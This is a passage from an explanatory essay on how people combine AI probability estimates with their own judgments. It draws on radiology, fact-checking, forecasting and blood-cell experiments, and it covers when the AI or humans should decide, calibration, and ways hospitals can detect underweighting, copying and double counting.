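Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each X-ray: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who can see the AI's probability estimate. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed abnormality. For the lung abnormality, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the share of cases that should go to radiologists rises to about half. In most of those cases, the radiologist should not see the AI's estimate.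 Compared with having a radiologist read everything, the most accurate assignment makes fewer costly errors and saves about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

This result depends on radiologists' errors in updating. If they updated correctly, there would be no reason to hide the AI's estimate from them, and far more cases would go to radiologists with AI assistance. In an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the physician Eric Topol took the practical conclusion further, arguing for a clear separation between the work of AI systems and that of radiologists.

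The averages also hide large differences between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI than without it. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for traits that distinguish those who gained, using the same 227 radiologists but a wider set of 15 findings. Their accuracy on these was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was closer to their real accuracy, gained more, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation of calibration. Less accurate radiologists also gained more, as expected if they had more mistakes to correct.

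The evidence that better-calibrated radiologists benefit more from AI is weak. The link was no longer statistically significant when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration, or when he looked only at a group of 140 radiologists. It is still plausible, because a doctor who knows how often she is wrong would also know when to change her estimate in response to the AI's. But the evidence doesn't show that improving a radiologist's calibration would make the AI more useful to her.

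The experiment used past cases, so it can't show how radiologists treat an AI in their daily work. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positives at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected half of the positives, while others accepted nearly all.

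Growing agreement could mean that the radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or that they had stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in patient deaths, which is reassuring, but deaths are too rough a measure to distinguish these explanations. To distinguish them, a hospital would need to know how often the radiologists were right when they overruled the AI, and whether that rate changed.

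### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, followed up the radiology experiment with a task that needs no medical training. They asked 1,501 Americans to estimate the probability that each of 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia was true. They showed a calibrated version of GPT-4o's probability beside each statement. Participants could look things up online and earned money for accuracy.

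When the AI's figure was 0.5, people were right about 62% of the time, so they knew or found out things that the figure didn't reflect. But when the figure was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better to copy the AI's answer. They were also far too confident. 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true, and 16% of those they called certainly true were false.

As in the radiology experiment, people moved too little in response to the AI, but the reason seems to be different. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence about the right weight and their own evidence too much. This contrast may exist because the two experiments define a person's own evidence differently. The radiology study used the radiologists' stated probabilities, so any exaggeration was already part of the starting point. The fact-checking study first estimated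 how much people's private evidence was really worth, so exaggeration appeared as excess weight on that evidence. The definitions can't explain the whole contrast, though, because the radiology results were much the same when the researchers calibrated the stated probabilities.

The remedy depends on the cause, because someone who doubts the AI needs to see its record, while someone who overrates herself needs to see her own. Few of the radiologists seem to have openly distrusted the AI either, since only 16% said afterwards that it was inaccurate.

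The fact-checkers had less opportunity to double count, because their unaided opinions were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones).

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. In *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, the design agency Big Medium summarises the lesson as favouring joint work on creative tasks, since decisions may go better when the person or the AI makes them alone. Big Medium also notes that only three of the experiments divided the work according to what each side did well.

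The fact-checking study tested that kind of division directly. In a second stage, each new participant judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. The table compares four of these with the AI alone and with the best formula the researchers could find for combining people's answers with the AI's figures:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's figure | 68.9% |
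| People, with the AI's figure | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its figure | 74.7% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people with its figure | 74.9% |
| Best formula for combining the two | 75.3% |

Showing people the AI's figure improved their accuracy by more than three points, but they still did slightly worse than the AI, which matches the older finding. People and the AI did better together than either did alone when the AI judged the statements for which its figure was close to 0 or 1 and people judged the rest. With the work divided this way, showing people the AI's figure for their statements made no detectable difference.

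So a team can beat its better member, but here it did so by using only one member's answer for each statement. The formula had both opinions on every statement but did little better, partly because people's answers added almost nothing when the AI was confident. Combining opinions may help more in radiology, because a patient's history can matter even when the AI is sure about the X-ray.

The advantage may also disappear as AI improves. The researchers ran the experiment in 2024 with GPT-4o, then a leading model. They have since used the original participants' behaviour to estimate the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, without testing new participants. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

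### The test that forecasting could provide

Forecasts of future events allow a cleaner comparison because nobody can look up the answer, and the outcome shows who was right without a panel of experts. Researchers can then compare the probabilities directly using a proper scoring rule.

Most of the forecasting results described earlier score AI systems alone or against a betting market. Such a market is a demanding human standard because it pools many people's opinions, and some of those people may have consulted an AI. But these results don't measure how seeing an AI's estimate affects a forecaster's own accuracy.

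They do allow a calculation of when a mixture would help. For any set of questions, the Brier score of the simple average of two forecasts is

$$\text{score of average} = \frac{\text{score}_1 + \text{score}_2}{2} - \frac{\text{average squared gap}}{4}$$

where the gap is the difference between the two forecasts on a question. Suppose a person scores 0.17 and an AI scores 0.19. Averaging beats the person only if the average squared gap is above 0.04, which means that the two forecasts typically differ by more than 20 percentage points. If they typically differ by 25 points, the average scores about 0.164. If they differ by only 10, it scores 0.1775, and she would do better alone.

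This also gives a way to check whether someone uses an AI's forecasts well. For each event, she writes down a probability, sees the AI's, and writes down a second one. After the events, she scores her first forecasts, the AI's, her second forecasts, and the simple average of her first and the AI's. If her second forecasts score worse than the simple average, she should use the average instead. If they score better, she has some skill at telling when to follow the AI, and she would lose the benefit of that skill by using the average.

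### Should people see a calibrated number?

If people give an AI's estimate too little weight, the AI's designers might be tempted to exaggerate it. With the radiologists' weight of 0.26 and a base rate of one half, an AI whose estimate is 0.30 would have to display 0.04 for a radiologist to respond as she should.

Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that people could make more accurate decisions with an AI's help when it displayed more extreme confidence than its accuracy justified, because they trusted it more. Cao and colleagues found that people benefited from seeing confidence scores, but that calibrating the scores made no difference. Nalisnick and colleagues, who discuss both studies, point to Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's explanation that an AI that is calibrated on average may still be misaligned with the user's own confidence, so better average calibration needn't lead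 to better decisions.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) found a benefit from miscalibration in the opposite direction. In the experiment, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They first judged 100 images and learned the right answer for each one. They then judged another 100 and, after each judgment, saw the output of an AI that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged 180 images with no AI and no feedback.

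Each group of participants saw the same AI's output in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and therefore close to 0 or 1 for most images. A third saw only the words for the two categories.

Only the group that saw the cautious figures became better calibrated. Its average calibration error, measured as a component of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors hardly changed. A typical estimate of 0.9 from this group had corresponded to an actual frequency of about 0.67, and now corresponded to about 0.77. The participants were still overconfident, but much less so.

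The participants who had seen cautious figures learned to be less sure about everything, rather than learning which images were hard. All three groups became about three or four percentage points more accurate, with no clear difference between them. When the researchers corrected everyone's answers for general overconfidence, the group that had seen cautious figures was no better than the others at separating cancerous cells from healthy ones.

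That was the right lesson for them, because they were right only about 70% of the time. An AI that is right 94% of the time should usually be nearly certain, but its certainty is a bad example for a beginner who can't match its accuracy. The paper also mentions a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, in which working with an AI shifted people's confidence in themselves towards the AI's average confidence. Most of them were already overconfident, and the shift made their overconfidence worse.

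These findings are compatible with Vodrahalli's because the studies measured different things. An exaggerated probability may improve a decision that someone makes while looking at it, and a cautious one may improve the judgments she later makes without the AI. Because these goals require opposite distortions, it is hard to recommend any particular one. The blood-cell experiment also tested only one task, with beginners, in a single session of about an hour, so we don't know whether the improvement lasts or whether experienced doctors would show it.

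The reasons to keep the calibrated figure for actual decisions are stronger. Showing 0.04 instead of 0.30 might help a radiologist who underweights the AI, but it would badly mislead a colleague who copies the number. It would do more harm when a reader double counts, because it makes the repeated evidence look stronger. Agarwal and colleagues add that exaggeration may stop working once users notice it. A hospital could still use cautious figures for training, as long as it tells the trainees what the figures are. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* also says that any altered figure must be disclosed and the calibrated one must stay available.

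### Finding the errors in a hospital's own records

A hospital can look for the same errors if it has the AI's probability for each patient, the doctor's probabilities before and after seeing it, and the outcome.

If a doctor mostly ignores the AI, her final probabilities will stay close to her first ones, and she'll do worse than the AI on cases where its probability is near 0 or 1. The fact-checkers showed this pattern clearly.

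Copying is harder to detect, because a doctor who agrees with a good AI is usually right to do so. It is easier to see when she has evidence that the AI lacks. If the patient's history led her to a first estimate of 0.80 and her final estimate is 0.30, she has disregarded the history. Spending less time can also be a sign of copying. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave 0.5, although Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort did little harm to their accuracy.

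Double counting can be detected in cases where the doctor and the AI agree. If both start at 0.80 and the doctor then moves to 0.94, 94% of such patients should turn out to be ill. If only 80% are, the AI's report added nothing to what she knew. The radiology experiment suggests also checking intermediate AI probabilities where the disease is rare, because they may be above the base rate and still be evidence against the disease for a doctor who has seen the scan.

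### What has been tried

The most obvious remedies have not worked well. Giving some of the radiologists a chance to win a $120 bonus for accuracy did not significantly change how the AI affected them. All of them had seen the AI's output for 50 example patients, but they still gave its evidence too little weight. Their training told them that the AI used only the X-ray, but they still had to work out how much of its opinion repeated their own.

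People often suggest that experts record their own estimate before seeing the AI's. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which experts gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. Every study used that order, so they can't show whether it works better than seeing the AI's advice first. In the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists also judged every patient without the AI before they saw its figures. The researchers used these radiologists' answers, among others, to estimate the low weight and the double counting, so recording a first estimate clearly doesn't eliminate these errors. It is still worth doing, because the hospital needs that estimate to measure the errors and to combine the two opinions by formula.

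The fact-checkers were about as accurate when they saw one of only three figures instead of the AI's exact probability. The figure was 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81, depending on whether the AI rated a statement as probably false, uncertain or probably true. They were right 72.5% of the time with these figures and 72.3% with the exact ones. A rough signal may therefore be enough for someone who only has to say yes or no, but a doctor whose decision depends on whether the probability is above 0.05 or 0.95 would need more detail.

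Combining the estimates by formula can avoid both of the radiologists' errors by giving the AI its proper weight and allowing for the overlap. On the radiologists' data, the formula scored 0.88 on the ranking measure, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, whereas the radiologists gained nothing on average when they combined the estimates themselves. But both research teams warn that people may change what they report if they know a formula will use it. A doctor who expects the formula to shrink her 0.80 might enter 0.95 instead. If the hospital scored her first estimate with a proper scoring rule, she would have a reason to report what she believed, but neither experiment tested whether that would be enough.
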